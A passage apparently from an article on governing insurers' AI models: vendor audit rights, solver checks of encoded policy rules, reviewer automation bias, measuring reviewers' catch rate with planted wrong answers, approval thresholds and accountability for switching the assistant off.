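Regulators have addressed dependence on suppliers in general terms. Charltons Quantum reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has told firms to strengthen their governance of third-party dependencies and prepare for more scrutiny under the UK's Critical Third Parties regime. That regime is for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. It suits a cloud outage better than a misread waiting period, which could give thousands of people wrong answers without any system outage.

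The NAIC bulletin addresses the problem more directly. It expects insurers to examine their suppliers and, where possible, to secure audit rights in their contracts. For a checker, those rights should include access to the coded rules, because an insurer that sees only verdicts can't compare the code with the law.

The insurer could also have its own experts encode the 10 or 20 rules that matter most, and use a solver to look for cases where their version and the vendor's disagree. If the vendor writes its rules in a standard notation such as SMT-LIB, the insurer can run this comparison with another company's solver. A standard notation would also make it easier to change vendors. The DRCF paper identifies changing vendors as a possible difficulty with AI agents.

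### Can people catch what the checker flags?

When a checker stops an answer, the usual plan is to send it to an employee. Some regulators doubt this is much of a safeguard. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggest that keeping overall accountability matters more.

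Their doubt applies especially to checkers, because employees who see mostly false alarms may start approving the assistant's answers without reading them. The EU AI Act calls this tendency to over-rely on a machine's output "automation bias". It requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of the tendency, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

The insurer could measure how many wrong answers its reviewers catch by slipping 50 old answers that it knows to be wrong into the review queue each month, with software to ensure that none reaches a customer. If the reviewers catch 40, their catch rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 67% to 89%. A rate that falls from month to month would suggest that the reviewers have stopped reading carefully.

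Reviewers' decisions also help to test the rules. If reviewers overrule the same rule in 45 of 50 cases, either the rule is wrong or the reviewers have misunderstood it, and an expert should find out which. The insurer can find out only if reviewers record a reason for each decision.

Human review is also more useful when it is rare, because an employee who sees ten difficult cases a day has time to check the policy. The DRCF paper recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval. An insurer might require approval for every payment above $5,000 and every refusal that depends on an exclusion, and let the assistant correct smaller errors itself.

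No employee sees the answers that the checker passes, but someone at the insurer still has to be accountable for them. In practice, that person must choose the thresholds, arrange for experts to examine a random sample of released answers, and have the authority to switch the assistant off.
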